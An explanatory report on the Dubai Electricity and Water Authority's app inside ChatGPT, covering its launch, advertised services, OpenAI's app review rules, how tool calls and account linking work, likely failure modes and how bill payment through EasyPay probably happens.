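# DEWA's services inside ChatGPT

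## What DEWA launched in February 2026

On 8 February 2026 the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA), a utility in the United Arab Emirates, announced an app inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. According to the announcement, customers could now ask ChatGPT for information about their DEWA bills and accounts, and for help with them. They could also find electric car chargers, get directions to the nearest one, and look up the locations, opening hours and contact details of DEWA's customer service centres. In its press release DEWA (2026) called itself the first government entity and the first utility in the world to offer services through AI platforms. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what counts as a service and as an AI platform.

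DEWA already had a website, a smartphone app and Rammas, a virtual assistant in service since 2017. From February 2026, customers could also ask questions in ChatGPT, for example about an electricity bill, without going to any of DEWA's own channels.

### A government authority with shareholders

DEWA was formed in 1992, when the Dubai Electricity Company and the Dubai Water Department merged. It generates electricity, desalinates seawater, and distributes power and water across the emirate. It is Dubai's exclusive provider of both, according to its results for the first quarter of 2026 (DEWA, 2026). The group also owns 80% of Empower, a district cooling company, as well as a bottled-water business and a digital services company, Digital DEWA.

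DEWA, the organisation behind the ChatGPT app, is both a public authority and a listed company. Power Line's *DEWA invests over AED10 billion in transmission grid expansion in UAE* (2026) calls it state-owned, and DEWA calls itself a government entity. Its shares have traded on the Dubai Financial Market since April 2022 under its full name, Dubai Electricity and Water Authority PJSC (public joint stock company). It therefore answers to the government of Dubai and also reports profits to investors every quarter. DEWA earned 7.63 billion dirhams after tax in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of 25.74 billion, according to Emarat Al Youm's *7.63 مليارات درهم صافي أرباح «ديوا» في 9 أشهر* (2026).

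The quarterly reports also show roughly how many customers the app could reach. DEWA had 1.347 million customer accounts at the end of March 2026. Gulf Construction's *Dewa posts record $3.8bn revenue in H1; net profit up 15pc* (2026) reported that it added 18,220 more in the second quarter, which brings the total to about 1.365 million at the end of June. Adding the 72,718 accounts DEWA gained over twelve months to the Dubai Media Office's figure of 1,292,487 a year earlier gives the same total. A family of five may share one account, and a company may hold many, so the total is not a count of people. All account holders are potential users of a bill enquiry, but the total doesn't show how many have tried one in ChatGPT.

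### What an app in ChatGPT is

A ChatGPT app is a connection that an outside organisation builds and OpenAI reviews. It lets ChatGPT fetch that organisation's information or act in its systems, and the customer installs nothing on a phone. Users find and connect apps in the Apps Directory, a catalogue inside ChatGPT. By September 2026 OpenAI was presenting it as a plugin directory.

The app uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for messages between chatbots and outside software, first developed by the AI company Anthropic. An MCP server is the organisation's program that receives ChatGPT's requests and returns data. The app's owner or a contractor runs it. The server offers tools, each a named function that does one job. One tool might look up the amount owing on an account, and another might list nearby car chargers. DEWA has not published the names or number of its tools,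 so these examples are plausible guesses based on the services it advertises.

OpenAI's software kit for developers, the Apps SDK, extends MCP so that an app can show a map or a playlist in the conversation as well as text. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) gives the example of a user who is discussing buying a home and browses property listings on an interactive map in the chat. A map of car chargers would be a natural use of the same feature.

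### From October to February

ChatGPT apps were still new when DEWA made its announcement. OpenAI introduced them on 6 October 2025 with seven partners: Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow. None was a government body or utility. Apps were available from that day to logged-in users on the free and individual paid plans everywhere except the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so users in Dubai on those plans were eligible. Outside developers could build and test apps with a preview of the kit but could not yet publish them.

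On 17 December 2025, OpenAI began accepting app submissions and opened the directory. Developers had to supply the technical details of their MCP connection, testing guidelines, information for the directory entry, a privacy policy and a list of countries where the app should be available. OpenAI said in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) that the first approved apps would appear gradually in the new year.

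DEWA announced its app 53 days after submissions opened, making it one of the early arrivals. DEWA could have started building it before submissions opened, since the preview kit had been available since October, about four months before the announcement. DEWA has not said when it started work, when it submitted the app or when OpenAI approved it.

The schedule is less surprising given how little the first version had to do. Most of the services DEWA announced simply look up information for the customer, which fits OpenAI's advice to developers at the time to build "tightly scoped" apps. Addresses and opening hours are public and seldom change, but bills and account details are harder to provide because the system has to establish whose account it is before it shows anything.

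### Two lists of services

DEWA's descriptions of the app in the press release and the directory entry do not quite match. App Tracker, a third-party site that catalogues ChatGPT apps, has a copy of the entry on its page *DEWA*. The site added the app to its own catalogue on 21 April 2026 and last refreshed its copy on 29 May, when the version number was 1.0.0. The April date is not evidence that the app was missing from ChatGPT in February or March.

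| Subject | Press release, 8 February 2026 | Directory entry, copy of 29 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Bill enquiries and billing support | The outstanding amount |
| Payment | Absent | Instant payment through EasyPay |
| Account | Account details and support | Absent |
| Car chargers | Locations, and directions to the nearest station | Nearby locations, with availability |
| Customer Happiness Centres | Locations, working hours and contact channels | Locations |
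| Other services | More to come | "Explore DEWA services" |

Payment is the difference that matters most. In the directory entry DEWA tells customers that they can check what they owe and "pay instantly using EasyPay", its own payment service. In the press release it wrote nothing about paying. The gap is a wide one, since an app that only reports a balance can at worst give a wrong or private figure to somebody, while an app that takes part in a payment has a hand in moving money. (How much of the payment happens inside ChatGPT, and how much on DEWA's own pages, the word "instantly" leaves open.)

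DEWA was advertising bill payment in the directory by 29 May, but press reports of the launch do not settle when it became available. In *Dubai's DEWA launches services on ChatGPT in global first for government utilities*, Menon wrote that customers can "check and pay bills", but did not attribute the point about payment to anyone. Dubai Eye 103.8's *DEWA brings electricity and water services to ChatGPT* mentions checking bills but not paying them. The app may have taken payments from the first day and DEWA's press office may not have mentioned it. The version number, 1.0.0, fits that explanation because developers usually give it to a first public release, though they don't have to. But it would be odd for a utility to announce a world first and omit its most useful feature for customers, so payment may have been added a few weeks later.

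A smaller difference between the two descriptions is that the directory entry includes charger availability, while the press release covers only locations. DEWA's public charging network, EV Green Charger, had 2,223 charging points by the end of March 2026, some of them at stations DEWA licenses with other public bodies and private companies. A list of locations stays accurate for weeks, but availability can change from minute to minute as drivers plug in and leave, so an app needs a live feed from the network to report it reliably. If the directory entry is right, the app offers more than the press release promised, and a driver choosing between two stations would notice the difference.

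The directory entry is otherwise the less detailed of the two. It doesn't mention account details, billing support or the centres' working hours. This is weak evidence that the app lacks them, because a directory entry is a short advertisement and this one opens with the catch-all line "View bills, services and more." Its sample question is "What is my outstanding balance?", which is probably close to what DEWA expects most people to ask. The description is in both English and Arabic, but DEWA has not said whether the app answers equally well in both.

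### DEWA's reasons, and its promise of more

Saeed Mohammed Al Tayer, DEWA's managing director and chief executive, gave two main reasons for the launch. One was that customers' behaviour was undergoing "a fundamental shift" and AI platforms were becoming a primary channel for dealing with government and service bodies. DEWA offered no figures to support this. OpenAI had said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, and DEWA's customers might be among them, but that figure is worldwide and covers every use of the chatbot. It is weak evidence that people in Dubai want to deal with their water bills there.

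The other reason was prestige. Al Tayer wants DEWA to be the world's first "AI-native" utility, and he presented the launch as following directives on AI leadership from Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum. This motive is ordinary for a government body, and it helps explain why the announcement so heavily emphasized being first.

DEWA presented the app as part of a larger initiative called "AI Integration and Operating Services". It described the aim as a single secure framework for delivering its services through outside platforms that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Al Tayer also mentioned multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs divide a task among themselves. ChatGPT is the only platform that DEWA named in February. However, OpenAI released the Apps SDK as open source so that apps built with it could run on any platform that adopts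 the standard. DEWA could therefore, in principle, reuse much of the same work for another company's chatbot, though it did not say in February whether it planned to.

DEWA also promised to introduce further services gradually, within its rules on governance, security and privacy, but it didn't name them or give dates. It has since announced a good deal about AI, nearly all of it about its own systems. In July 2026 DEWA (2026) reported that it had put agentic AI, software that carries out steps of a task with less work by staff, into its website, smartphone app and internal platforms. Al Tayer again mentioned services connected to global AI platforms, but the announcement included no new ChatGPT service. In August DEWA repeated its claim to be first in a statement carried by Aletihad's *DEWA achieves 7.4 million digital transactions in H1 2026* (2026), which also named no new ChatGPT service.

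The largest announcement came on 3 December 2026, when DEWA said that it had converted all 21 of its services to agentic ones (Al Bayan, *كهرباء ومياه دبي تنجز تحويل 21 خدمة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026). This matters for judging the ChatGPT app because much of DEWA's business lies outside balance enquiries. The last five services to convert were refunds, checks on electricity and water consumption, two kinds of no-objection certificate for building and infrastructure work, and demolition permits. Demolition permits may never belong in a chatbot, but a household with an unexpectedly high bill might well want to ask ChatGPT why. DEWA now has an AI agent that analyses consumption data and helps identify likely causes, but it has not announced any way to reach that agent through the ChatGPT app.

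## How ChatGPT finds the DEWA app and gets an answer from it

A customer who asks ChatGPT about an electricity bill gets DEWA's own figure only if OpenAI has approved the app, the customer has found and connected it, ChatGPT's model selects it for that question, and DEWA's server responds. DEWA has not published what it submitted to OpenAI, so most of the detail in this section comes from OpenAI's rules for all apps. Many of those rules are the November 2026 versions, which may be stricter than the ones DEWA met in February.

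### What OpenAI checks

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* describe how OpenAI now reviews an app. The developer first proves its identity, and OpenAI rejects any app that uses an unverified business name. The server must have a public address. The developer then selects "Scan Tools", and OpenAI's system copies the server's descriptions of its tools into the submission: each tool's name, purpose, inputs and result format. ChatGPT's model later uses the same descriptions to choose a tool, so a vague description can cause problems both during review and when the model makes that choice.

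The developer also supplies test prompts and the answers they should produce. If a tool requires customers to sign in, the reviewers must be able to open a demo account with only a username and password, without a code sent by text message. DEWA would therefore have to create a fictional customer with bills, whose account skips any extra login check that real customers face. OpenAI commonly rejects apps because it can't connect to the server, a test prompt gives the wrong result, or a tool returns personal data that the privacy policy doesn't disclose.

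Each tool also has three true-or-false labels, which indicate whether it only reads data, whether it can do something irreversible, and whether it reaches the public internet or other open-ended destinations. A balance lookup should be read-only and confined to the customer's account, but a tool that makes a payment can't be read-only. Under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the labels inform ChatGPT's safeguards but don't grant permissions, so DEWA's server must still check what each customer may see.

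The same guidelines require the app as a whole to suit users as young as 13, work on both phones and computers, and return only data relevant to the request. If DEWA offers a feature on its website, the ChatGPT version may not be worse. The directory text may not contain unverifiable claims or comparisons with other products. This may be why the directory entry, unlike the press release, doesn't mention being first in the world, though the entry advertises balance enquiries and had little reason to mention it anyway.

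The rules against impostors may be the most useful of these for a utility, because a fake DEWA app could collect account details from people who had searched for the real one. OpenAI bars impersonation and won't approve apps that are mainly unofficial connectors to someone else's service. The directory entry names Dubai Electricity & Water Authority as the publisher, and under the current rules OpenAI would have to verify that name before listing it.

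After an app is approved, the developer still has to publish it before it appears in the directory. OpenAI also asks developers to contact its press office before they announce an app. If that rule applied in February, OpenAI may have known before the public did that DEWA claimed to be first, but that wouldn't mean OpenAI had checked the claim.

After an app is published, OpenAI periodically fetches the tool descriptions from the app's server and compares them with the published ones. If the developer has deleted a tool, OpenAI removes it from the published list at once. New tools become available after they pass automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its old description until the new one passes. These tool changes don't require a new version of the app, but changes to the submitted directory text do.

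That difference bears on when DEWA added bill payment. If the text rule already applied in the spring, and if the version number 1.0.0 in the May copy of the entry counts published versions, then EasyPay was probably in the text from the start. Both conditions are uncertain, so this is only modest evidence that bill payment was included in February.

The review covers what the tools are supposed to do, but can't guarantee the answers they give later. Tool calls go to DEWA's live server, and OpenAI lets developers change the data or fix the code behind a tool without a new review, as long as the published description still fits. An approved app can therefore return a wrong balance if DEWA's billing records contain an error. OpenAI can also remove any app at any time, for any reason and without notice.

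### How customers find the app

When DEWA launched its app, customers could open ChatGPT's app directory from the tools menu or at its own web address, and browse the featured apps or search for any published one. After connecting an app, they could call it by typing @ and its name or by selecting it from the tools menu. OpenAI was also experimenting with suggesting apps during conversations, based on the subject, how people used apps, and their preferences. A customer who complained about the cost of air conditioning might have seen the DEWA app suggested, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often that happened.

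The routes are similar now but have different names. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* directs users to a Plugins page in the sidebar, with categories such as Popular and New & Noteworthy. Once a user installs a plugin, ChatGPT uses it automatically when it seems relevant, and the user can still call it with @ or from a menu. A customer who connected the DEWA app months ago can ask about a bill and may get DEWA's figure without naming DEWA.

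A customer who has never heard of the DEWA app is unlikely to come across it in the plugin directory. OpenAI selects the plugins that appear on the directory's main pages, and few are selected when they are published. Developers can't ask to be included. Users can find other plugins only through a direct link or by searching for their names. OpenAI also has an "OpenAI Verified" badge for plugins it has reviewed with selected developers for quality, reliability and usefulness. DEWA has not announced that its app has one.

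On 21 August 2026 OpenAI changed its plugin rankings on the web and on phones to favour plugins that people keep using after they install them, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. It is unclear whether this helps a utility. Most households have no reason to check their electricity bill more than about once a month, while somebody might use a music app every day. DEWA will do badly if OpenAI counts how often people use a plugin, however satisfied its customers are. It could do well if OpenAI only counts whether people return, since a monthly bill is about as good a reason to return as any app offers.

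DEWA can also reach customers without relying on the directory's rankings. It already bills every account holder, and OpenAI lets developers link to their directory page from elsewhere, so DEWA could include that link in each electronic bill. This would reach more of its customers than a high ranking in a worldwide directory.

### What happens when a customer asks for a balance

Take the directory entry's sample question, "What is my outstanding balance?", and suppose that the customer who asks it has connected the app, signed in, and has two accounts, one for an apartment and one for a shop. (How DEWA knows who the customer is, and how the payment works, are matters for the next section.)

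OpenAI's *MCP server* describes a tool call in four steps. ChatGPT gets the list of tools from the server. The model selects one and fills in its inputs. The server checks the request, does the work and returns a result. The model then uses that result to continue the conversation.

The model chooses a tool by comparing the question with the tools' descriptions. One description might begin "Returns the amount the customer currently owes", and another "Lists charging stations". Since May 2026 ChatGPT has also used general instructions from the server, which can explain how the tools work together (OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* records the change). DEWA could, for example, use them to tell the model to look up a balance before it offers payment.

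The model then produces a short structured message. DEWA's real tool names are unknown, so this request is an illustration with an invented name and input, and it leaves out some technical fields:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_outstanding_balance",
    "arguments": { "accounts": "all" }
  }
}
```

The customer didn't say which property the question was about, so the model filled in "all", though it could reasonably have asked. The request doesn't contain the rest of the conversation, and OpenAI forbids tools from requesting it. It also doesn't contain the customer's name or password, because the server should identify the customer from the sign-in that accompanies the request.

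ChatGPT may ask for permission before it sends the request. Since June 2026, users have been able to choose when connected apps need their approval. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists "Allow low-risk actions" as the default. A customer with that setting could probably see a balance without approving the lookup, but one who chose "Always ask" would have to approve it first.

The request goes to DEWA's MCP server, which confirms that this customer may see these accounts and looks up the amounts in DEWA's records. It might then return something like this, again with invented values:

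```json
{
  "structuredContent": {
    "balances": [
      { "ref": "a1", "label": "Apartment",
        "amount_due": 412.60, "currency": "AED",
        "due_date": "2026-12-21" },
      { "ref": "a2", "label": "Shop",
        "amount_due": 1095.25, "currency": "AED",
        "due_date": "2026-12-14" }
    ]
  },
  "content": [
    { "type": "text",
      "text": "Two accounts have an amount due." }
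  ],
  "_meta": { "panel": "balance_cards" }
}
```

The result has three parts. The model can read the structured data and reuse it in later calls, and it can use the text to help write its answer. The last part, "_meta", holds data that ChatGPT's software uses but the model doesn't see, such as which panel to display. OpenAI recommends stable identifiers so that later tools can refer to the same records. Here the identifiers are "a1" and "a2", which don't reveal a real account number. If the customer next asks about "the shop", the model can send "a2" to another tool.

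ChatGPT now writes the reply. It might tell the customer that 412.60 dirhams is due on the apartment by 21 December and 1,095.25 dirhams on the shop by 14 December, or 1,507.85 dirhams in total. The model calculates the total itself, since DEWA's data doesn't include it, and this is helpful if the sum is correct.

ChatGPT may also show a panel from the app beside or below the text. The DEWA app probably has such a panel, since App Tracker labels the app "Interactive" and has four screenshots of it. DEWA could build the panel to display amounts directly from the server's result, without the model retyping them, so that customers could check the written answer against it. This check has been less reliable since October 2026, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to create its own visuals and interactive elements, such as calculators and bill splitters. A box showing an amount might now come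 from the model instead of DEWA.

### Finding the nearest free charger

A driver looking for a charger doesn't need a DEWA account, because the locations of public charging stations aren't private. The sequence is otherwise the same. The model picks a tool for finding chargers, the server checks the charging network's current data, and ChatGPT presents the results as text or on a map.

But the tool does need the driver's location, and OpenAI's rules make that awkward to get. Apps may receive an approximate location based on the user's internet address, which OpenAI describes as a general area like a city or region. For somebody in Dubai, that may only narrow the search to Dubai. DEWA's network has more than 2,000 charging points, so the app can't identify the nearest one from this alone.

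OpenAI tells developers not to request precise location data, including GPS coordinates and addresses. It also discourages fields for a city, and wants apps to get any location through a channel that ChatGPT controls. The app could instead let the driver choose from a map of the whole city, then link to a navigation service, which has its own permission to use the phone's location. The driver could also name a district in the question, but the rules don't make clear whether a tool may have an input for it.

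DEWA promised directions to the nearest station in its press release, so it must have found a solution. It may have used one of these, or OpenAI may have applied looser rules in February. A tool that has only the driver's city might offer a vacant charger 30 kilometres away as "nearby".

A smaller problem is that "free" is ambiguous. The driver probably means that no other car is using the charger, but could mean that charging costs nothing. The directory entry mentions availability but not prices. A good tool description would define "available" as unoccupied, and the model could then make that clear in its answer.

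### What can go wrong

The most basic failure is that ChatGPT doesn't call the app. The customer may not have connected it, or the model may not identify it as relevant. It also happens in temporary chats, which don't use plugins by default. The failure usually does little harm when the question is about a balance, because the model has no access to the figure and its reply should make that clear.

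ChatGPT's Memory feature makes this less safe. When it is on, ChatGPT may remember relevant information from an app, unless the app restricts it. A customer who asked about a bill in November and paid it the same day could ask again in December and get November's amount, which would look right because it was correct a month earlier.

Questions about public information carry a different risk, because the model can answer them without calling the app. If somebody asks when a DEWA customer centre opens, the model can give a plausible answer from its training or an old web page. Opening hours often change during Ramadan, so an answer that is correct for most of the year could send a customer there when the centre is closed. Calling the app by name with @ makes this mistake less likely.

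ChatGPT can also call the wrong tool. OpenAI's *Define tools* warns that similar tools with overlapping descriptions could make it harder for the model to choose the right one. "How much is my bill?" might mean the amount of the latest bill or the total owed, including older debts. If DEWA has a tool for each, they could return different amounts that are both correct. The model might also pick the right tool but give it the wrong account, so a customer with accounts for an apartment and a shop might get the amount for the wrong property.

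OpenAI tells developers to test for these errors with a fixed set of prompts and to record recall and precision. If DEWA tries 100 questions that should trigger the balance tool and ChatGPT calls it for 90 of them, recall is 90%. If ChatGPT also calls the tool for 10 unrelated questions, 90 of its 100 calls were right, so precision is also 90%. A broader description of the tool would tend to raise recall and lower precision. OpenAI limits how broad a description can be by prohibiting wording that encourages the model to use a tool beyond its purpose.

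DEWA has published no results of this kind, so the app's real error rate is unknown. Good results from February would also be out of date, because OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT's models, and each model may respond differently to the same tool description. OpenAI moved users on the free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan, to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 and to GPT-6 Luna in October. Most paying subscribers now get GPT-6 Sol. Newer models are generally more capable, so errors have probably become rarer, but DEWA would have to rerun its tests to know.

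Even when the right tool returns the right data, the model can misreport it in its answer. It might swap the two due dates, add the amounts incorrectly, or describe a credit of 200 dirhams as a debt. Clear field names help, and so does a published description of the result's format, which OpenAI has recommended since May 2026 for tools that return structured data. Such mistakes should be rare with only two accounts and four numbers, but they become more likely when a property company asks about 60 accounts at once.

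A customer might also ask for something the app can't do, such as explain why a bill has doubled. OpenAI wants developers to make sure that such requests end in "an understandable limitation". ChatGPT might still offer an explanation, such as that the air conditioning probably ran more in the heat. That is a reasonable guess in August, but it wouldn't help a customer with a leaking pipe. The answer would be better if ChatGPT made clear which parts came from DEWA's records and which were its own guesses.

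Finally, DEWA's server may be down or slow. OpenAI requires apps to give a clear message or a fallback when errors occur, and it may remove unstable apps. A visible outage is the least harmful of these failures, since customers can go to DEWA's website instead. An update that only partly works is harder to spot. If DEWA renamed an input before the new description passed OpenAI's checks, ChatGPT would keep sending the old name, and the lookup could fail even though the server was running. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the old description until the new one is live.

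DEWA's records determine what a customer owes, so none of these errors changes the amount. A wrong answer about a charger or an opening time can lead to a wasted trip. After making a payment, the customer should check for DEWA's receipt. OpenAI gives similar advice about plugins for financial trades, where a message from ChatGPT doesn't prove that the provider completed the transaction.

### What has changed since the launch

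OpenAI has rebuilt much of the system around the DEWA app since February. On 9 July 2026, it replaced the App Directory with the Plugin Directory. Users now install plugins, which can contain apps and skills. Skills are written instructions for carrying out a task.

OpenAI said existing connections weren't affected, so a customer who connected the DEWA app in the spring shouldn't have had to reconnect it. Alpic, which sells software for building such apps, also told developers that OpenAI had already moved existing apps into the new section and that they had nothing to resubmit. Alpic's statement isn't direct evidence about DEWA's app, and the latest available copy of DEWA's entry dates from before the move.

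Some later changes to ChatGPT could make the app more useful without any work by DEWA. Since 23 September, ChatGPT's voice mode has supported plugins, including for free users if their plan supports the plugin. A driver could in principle ask aloud for a charger instead of typing.

OpenAI announced more than 20 launches at its developer conference on 29 September. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) included developer-built apps, with better ways for users to discover them, among the five that mattered. Plugins can now have "extensions", such as an icon in ChatGPT's sidebar that opens a full-screen app, or a panel that stays open beside the conversation. DEWA could use one for a permanent map of chargers. *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also improving how it ranks and suggests plugins in the directory and in conversations. Users still choose which plugins to use and approve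 access for each one.

Plugins can now also start a task when something happens in a connected service. For example, a DEWA plugin might notify ChatGPT of a new bill, and ChatGPT could compare it with the previous one without being asked. DEWA would have to add support for this, as it would for a sidebar map, and it has not announced either feature.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users worldwide, 50% more than a year earlier. If each DEWA account belonged to a different ChatGPT user, about one in 900 users would be a DEWA customer.

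Since 25 August, ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, has been able to use some websites that require a login, for Plus and Pro subscribers. This may matter more to DEWA than anything in the directory. One of OpenAI's examples is working out the utilities for a new apartment and signing up for the right plan, though Dubai has only one electricity company. The customer enters the login details, and ChatGPT asks for confirmation before making a payment.

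If DEWA's website permits this, a subscriber could use services there that DEWA's ChatGPT app doesn't offer, and DEWA wouldn't need to build anything. The app should still be faster and more reliable for checking a balance, because it gets the figure as structured data and doesn't have to navigate web pages. It is also available to people who don't pay for ChatGPT.

OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date for affected Enterprise workspaces (accounts for large organisations) and 11 February 2027 for some others. OpenAI will eventually retire custom GPTs on every ChatGPT plan and is notifying other users of their dates separately. DEWA's app is a connection to an MCP server, not a custom GPT, so it should continue to work. Anyone who has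 made an unofficial custom GPT to answer questions about DEWA's tariffs will have to move it to a plugin or lose it.

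## How the customer is identified and the bill is paid

DEWA has not said how its ChatGPT app identifies whose bill to show. The customer could sign in to DEWA and let ChatGPT use the account (account linking), or could type a reference number into the chat. The wording of the directory entry suggests the app uses a number, but isn't conclusive. Whichever method the app uses, the customer most likely pays on a DEWA page after logging in.

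### Signing in through account linking

Account linking uses OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets one service act for a customer at another without learning the customer's password. It needs an authorization server, which is the system that checks who the customer is and grants permission. DEWA's customers already log in to its website with a DEWA ID (a username and password) or with UAE Pass, the country's national digital identity, so DEWA could build on either. OpenAI's *Authentication* describes the sequence, which for a DEWA customer would go like this:

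1. ChatGPT asks DEWA's MCP server where customers sign in. The server replies with the address of the authorization server and can list the available permissions, such as reading bills.
2. ChatGPT identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably by pointing to a web document that OpenAI publishes for this purpose.
3. The first time the customer asks for something private, ChatGPT opens DEWA's login page. The customer logs in there and agrees to the permissions.
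4. The authorization server sends ChatGPT a temporary code. ChatGPT exchanges it for an access token, a string of characters that represents the customer's permission.
5. ChatGPT attaches the token to each later request. DEWA's server checks who issued the token, whether it is meant for this server, whether it has expired and what it permits, and only then looks up the bill.

A thief who intercepted the temporary code couldn't use it without a random secret that ChatGPT generates before the login. ChatGPT first sends the authorization server only a scrambled version of the secret, which nobody can feasibly unscramble, and must then send the secret itself to get the token. DEWA's server can also confirm that a request comes from ChatGPT, because ChatGPT presents a certificate when it connects.

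OpenAI leaves checking tokens to the app's owner. If DEWA's programmers forgot to check permissions, a token meant for reading bills might also work for changing an account. When a token has expired, DEWA's server should refuse the request, and ChatGPT then asks the customer to sign in again. According to OpenAI, disconnecting the app ends its access immediately.

An app can require a login for some tools and not others, which OpenAI's *Developer mode* calls "mixed authentication". DEWA could let anyone search for a car charger and require a login only for account details.

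### EasyPay and its number

DEWA's EasyPay service lets people pay with a reference number. It covers ordinary bills, electric car charging, estimates and several other charges, according to DEWA's *EasyPay*. For an ordinary bill, this number is the customer's contract account number, according to Bayut's *How to Pay DEWA Bills in Dubai*, a guide on a property website.

According to DEWA's *Bill Payment*, the customer enters the EasyPay number, presses "Enquire", reviews the information, confirms or changes the amount, and only then logs in with UAE Pass or a DEWA ID. The customer then chooses a card, Apple Pay, Samsung Pay or Noqodi, a local payment service. DEWA's *Tutorial Videos* shows that customers who pay by card enter the card details and then a one-time password from a text message. DEWA emails a receipt and credits the account immediately.

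DEWA's written steps and tutorial both include a login before payment, but Bayut's *How to pay DEWA bill via WhatsApp in Dubai* says customers can pay through EasyPay without logging in. DEWA is the better authority on its own website. Bayut may have been referring to the enquiry, which comes before the login, or to an older version of the service.

If customers can confirm the amount before they log in, anybody with the number can apparently find out what the account owes. The tutorial has customers edit the amount after they log in, so DEWA may have changed the order of the steps. DEWA doesn't document whether an enquiry also shows a name or an address. Its virtual assistant, Rammas, is stricter because customers review the amount only after they give the EasyPay number and log in.

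A contract account number is not very secret. DEWA emails it to new customers when they move in, and customers have to share it if they want someone else to pay their bill, as Bayut's *Frequently Asked Questions about DEWA* points out. A former flatmate or letting agent may well have it. The amount owed is only mildly sensitive, but it can show that a household has fallen behind on payments, and a run of very low bills suggests that nobody is home.

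### Which method the app probably uses

DEWA's directory entry names EasyPay, which is the best clue to how the app identifies customers. DEWA's website has a separate Bill Payment service that lets logged-in customers pick from their own accounts. If customers were already logged in to the ChatGPT app, that would be the natural service to connect. EasyPay makes more sense for an app that starts with a number. Such an app would also have been quicker to build, since DEWA could have left out account linking, and that would fit the app's early launch.

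The press release suggests that customers have to log in. DEWA promised "account details" and account support, and it would be careless to give those to anyone who types in a number. The directory entry's sample question about the balance fits both designs, because the app could reply by asking for the number. DEWA may also ask for only a number for balances and require a login for everything else.

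OpenAI tells developers that anything exposing customer-specific data "should authenticate users", though "should" leaves some room for a tool that returns only an amount to work without a login. Its plugin guidelines also forbid apps to collect passwords, one-time codes or government identifiers, so an app could not ask for a resident's Emirates ID number. A contract account number is probably acceptable because it identifies a supply contract, even though a government-owned body issues it.

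| | Account linking | Typed number |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer needs | A DEWA ID or UAE Pass | The EasyPay number |
| Which bills appear | Those of accounts under the customer's login | That of any account whose number the customer knows |
| Customer with several accounts | One question can cover them all | Probably one number at a time |
| Who else could see a balance | Somebody using the customer's ChatGPT | Anybody who has the number |
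| How to end access | Disconnect the app | The number keeps working |

The earlier example of a customer with an apartment and a shop assumed account linking. Without it, the customer would have to type a number for each, and ChatGPT would have to copy both correctly into its request. A wrong digit would usually produce an error but could bring up a stranger's bill.

Customers can find out whether the app uses account linking by connecting it. If ChatGPT opens a DEWA login page before it shows a balance, the app uses account linking. Customers can't check this from screenshots in the directory because OpenAI no longer shows them there.

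### Where the payment happens

Press reports don't make clear where customers pay. SceneNow's *Dubai Electricity & Water Authority Launches Services on ChatGPT* (2026) says, as Menon does, that customers can "check and pay" bills through ChatGPT. The shared phrase suggests that one report may have drawn on the other, so they shouldn't count as independent sources. Neither describes what happens after the customer decides to pay.

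OpenAI's rules bar apps from collecting card details. The standard method is external checkout, in which the app links to a payment page on its owner's website. OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* also describes two ways to pay without leaving ChatGPT. In one, the customer picks a card already saved with the merchant and confirms the purchase in the app's panel. The other uses ChatGPT's own payment sheet, which OpenAI offers only to selected marketplaces.

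DEWA has not announced that it has access to the payment sheet, and saved cards don't appear in its EasyPay instructions. Those instructions require a login, and paying by card also requires a code sent by text message. Both steps are much easier to handle on DEWA's own page. Rammas already works this way, sending customers to a separate payment gateway to enter their card details.

Most likely, then, the customer would ask for the balance, see that 412.60 dirhams is due, and follow a link to EasyPay, perhaps with the number already filled in. The customer would then log in and pay DEWA there. App Tracker's copy of the directory entry includes the claim that customers can "pay instantly". That would be true in the sense that DEWA credits the money at once, but the customer would still have to go through several screens.

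In April 2026, DEWA's list of official payment methods, *Bill Payment Channels*, included EasyPay, banks, petrol stations and cash machines, but not ChatGPT. This fits the explanation that ChatGPT only leads customers to EasyPay, because DEWA would then have no need to list it separately. However, DEWA may simply not have updated the page.

It is less clear how a bill payment fits OpenAI's rules on what apps may sell. In December 2025 OpenAI allowed developers to link to their own websites or apps "to complete transactions for physical goods", but didn't mention bills or services. The current guidelines still limit commerce to physical goods and prohibit the sale of digital products and services. Water is physical and electricity is debatable, but a DEWA bill can also include housing fees and sewerage charges for Dubai Municipality, which aren't goods.

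OpenAI may not regard paying a bill as a sale, since the household has already used the electricity and owes the money with or without the app. OpenAI may also have made an exception, or its reviewers may not have thought carefully about the distinction. DEWA's directory entry advertised payment in late May, so OpenAI had evidently tolerated it in some form. OpenAI separately prohibits apps that transfer money, which gives DEWA another reason to keep the payment on its own site.

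These limits may loosen. OpenAI tells developers it is working to support "a wider range of commerce use cases", but it has given no date for supporting bill payments.

### Dots and ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI has since introduced two products that might eventually take over monitoring and paying bills. Dots, which appeared in September 2026, are AI agents that keep working when the user is offline. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests, among other uses, having them catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal.

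Dots are available in the UAE. Lacsina reported from Dubai in *From finding deals to tracking bills* that Plus subscribers there, who pay 79.99 dirhams a month, get them at no extra charge if they are at least 18. A Dot can use apps with the user's permission, so it might be able to check a DEWA balance every month, but neither DEWA nor OpenAI has announced that this works. The second half of OpenAI's example wouldn't help, because DEWA has no competitor to switch to. A Dot could still detect that a bill had doubled, which might help a customer find a leaking pipe a few weeks sooner.

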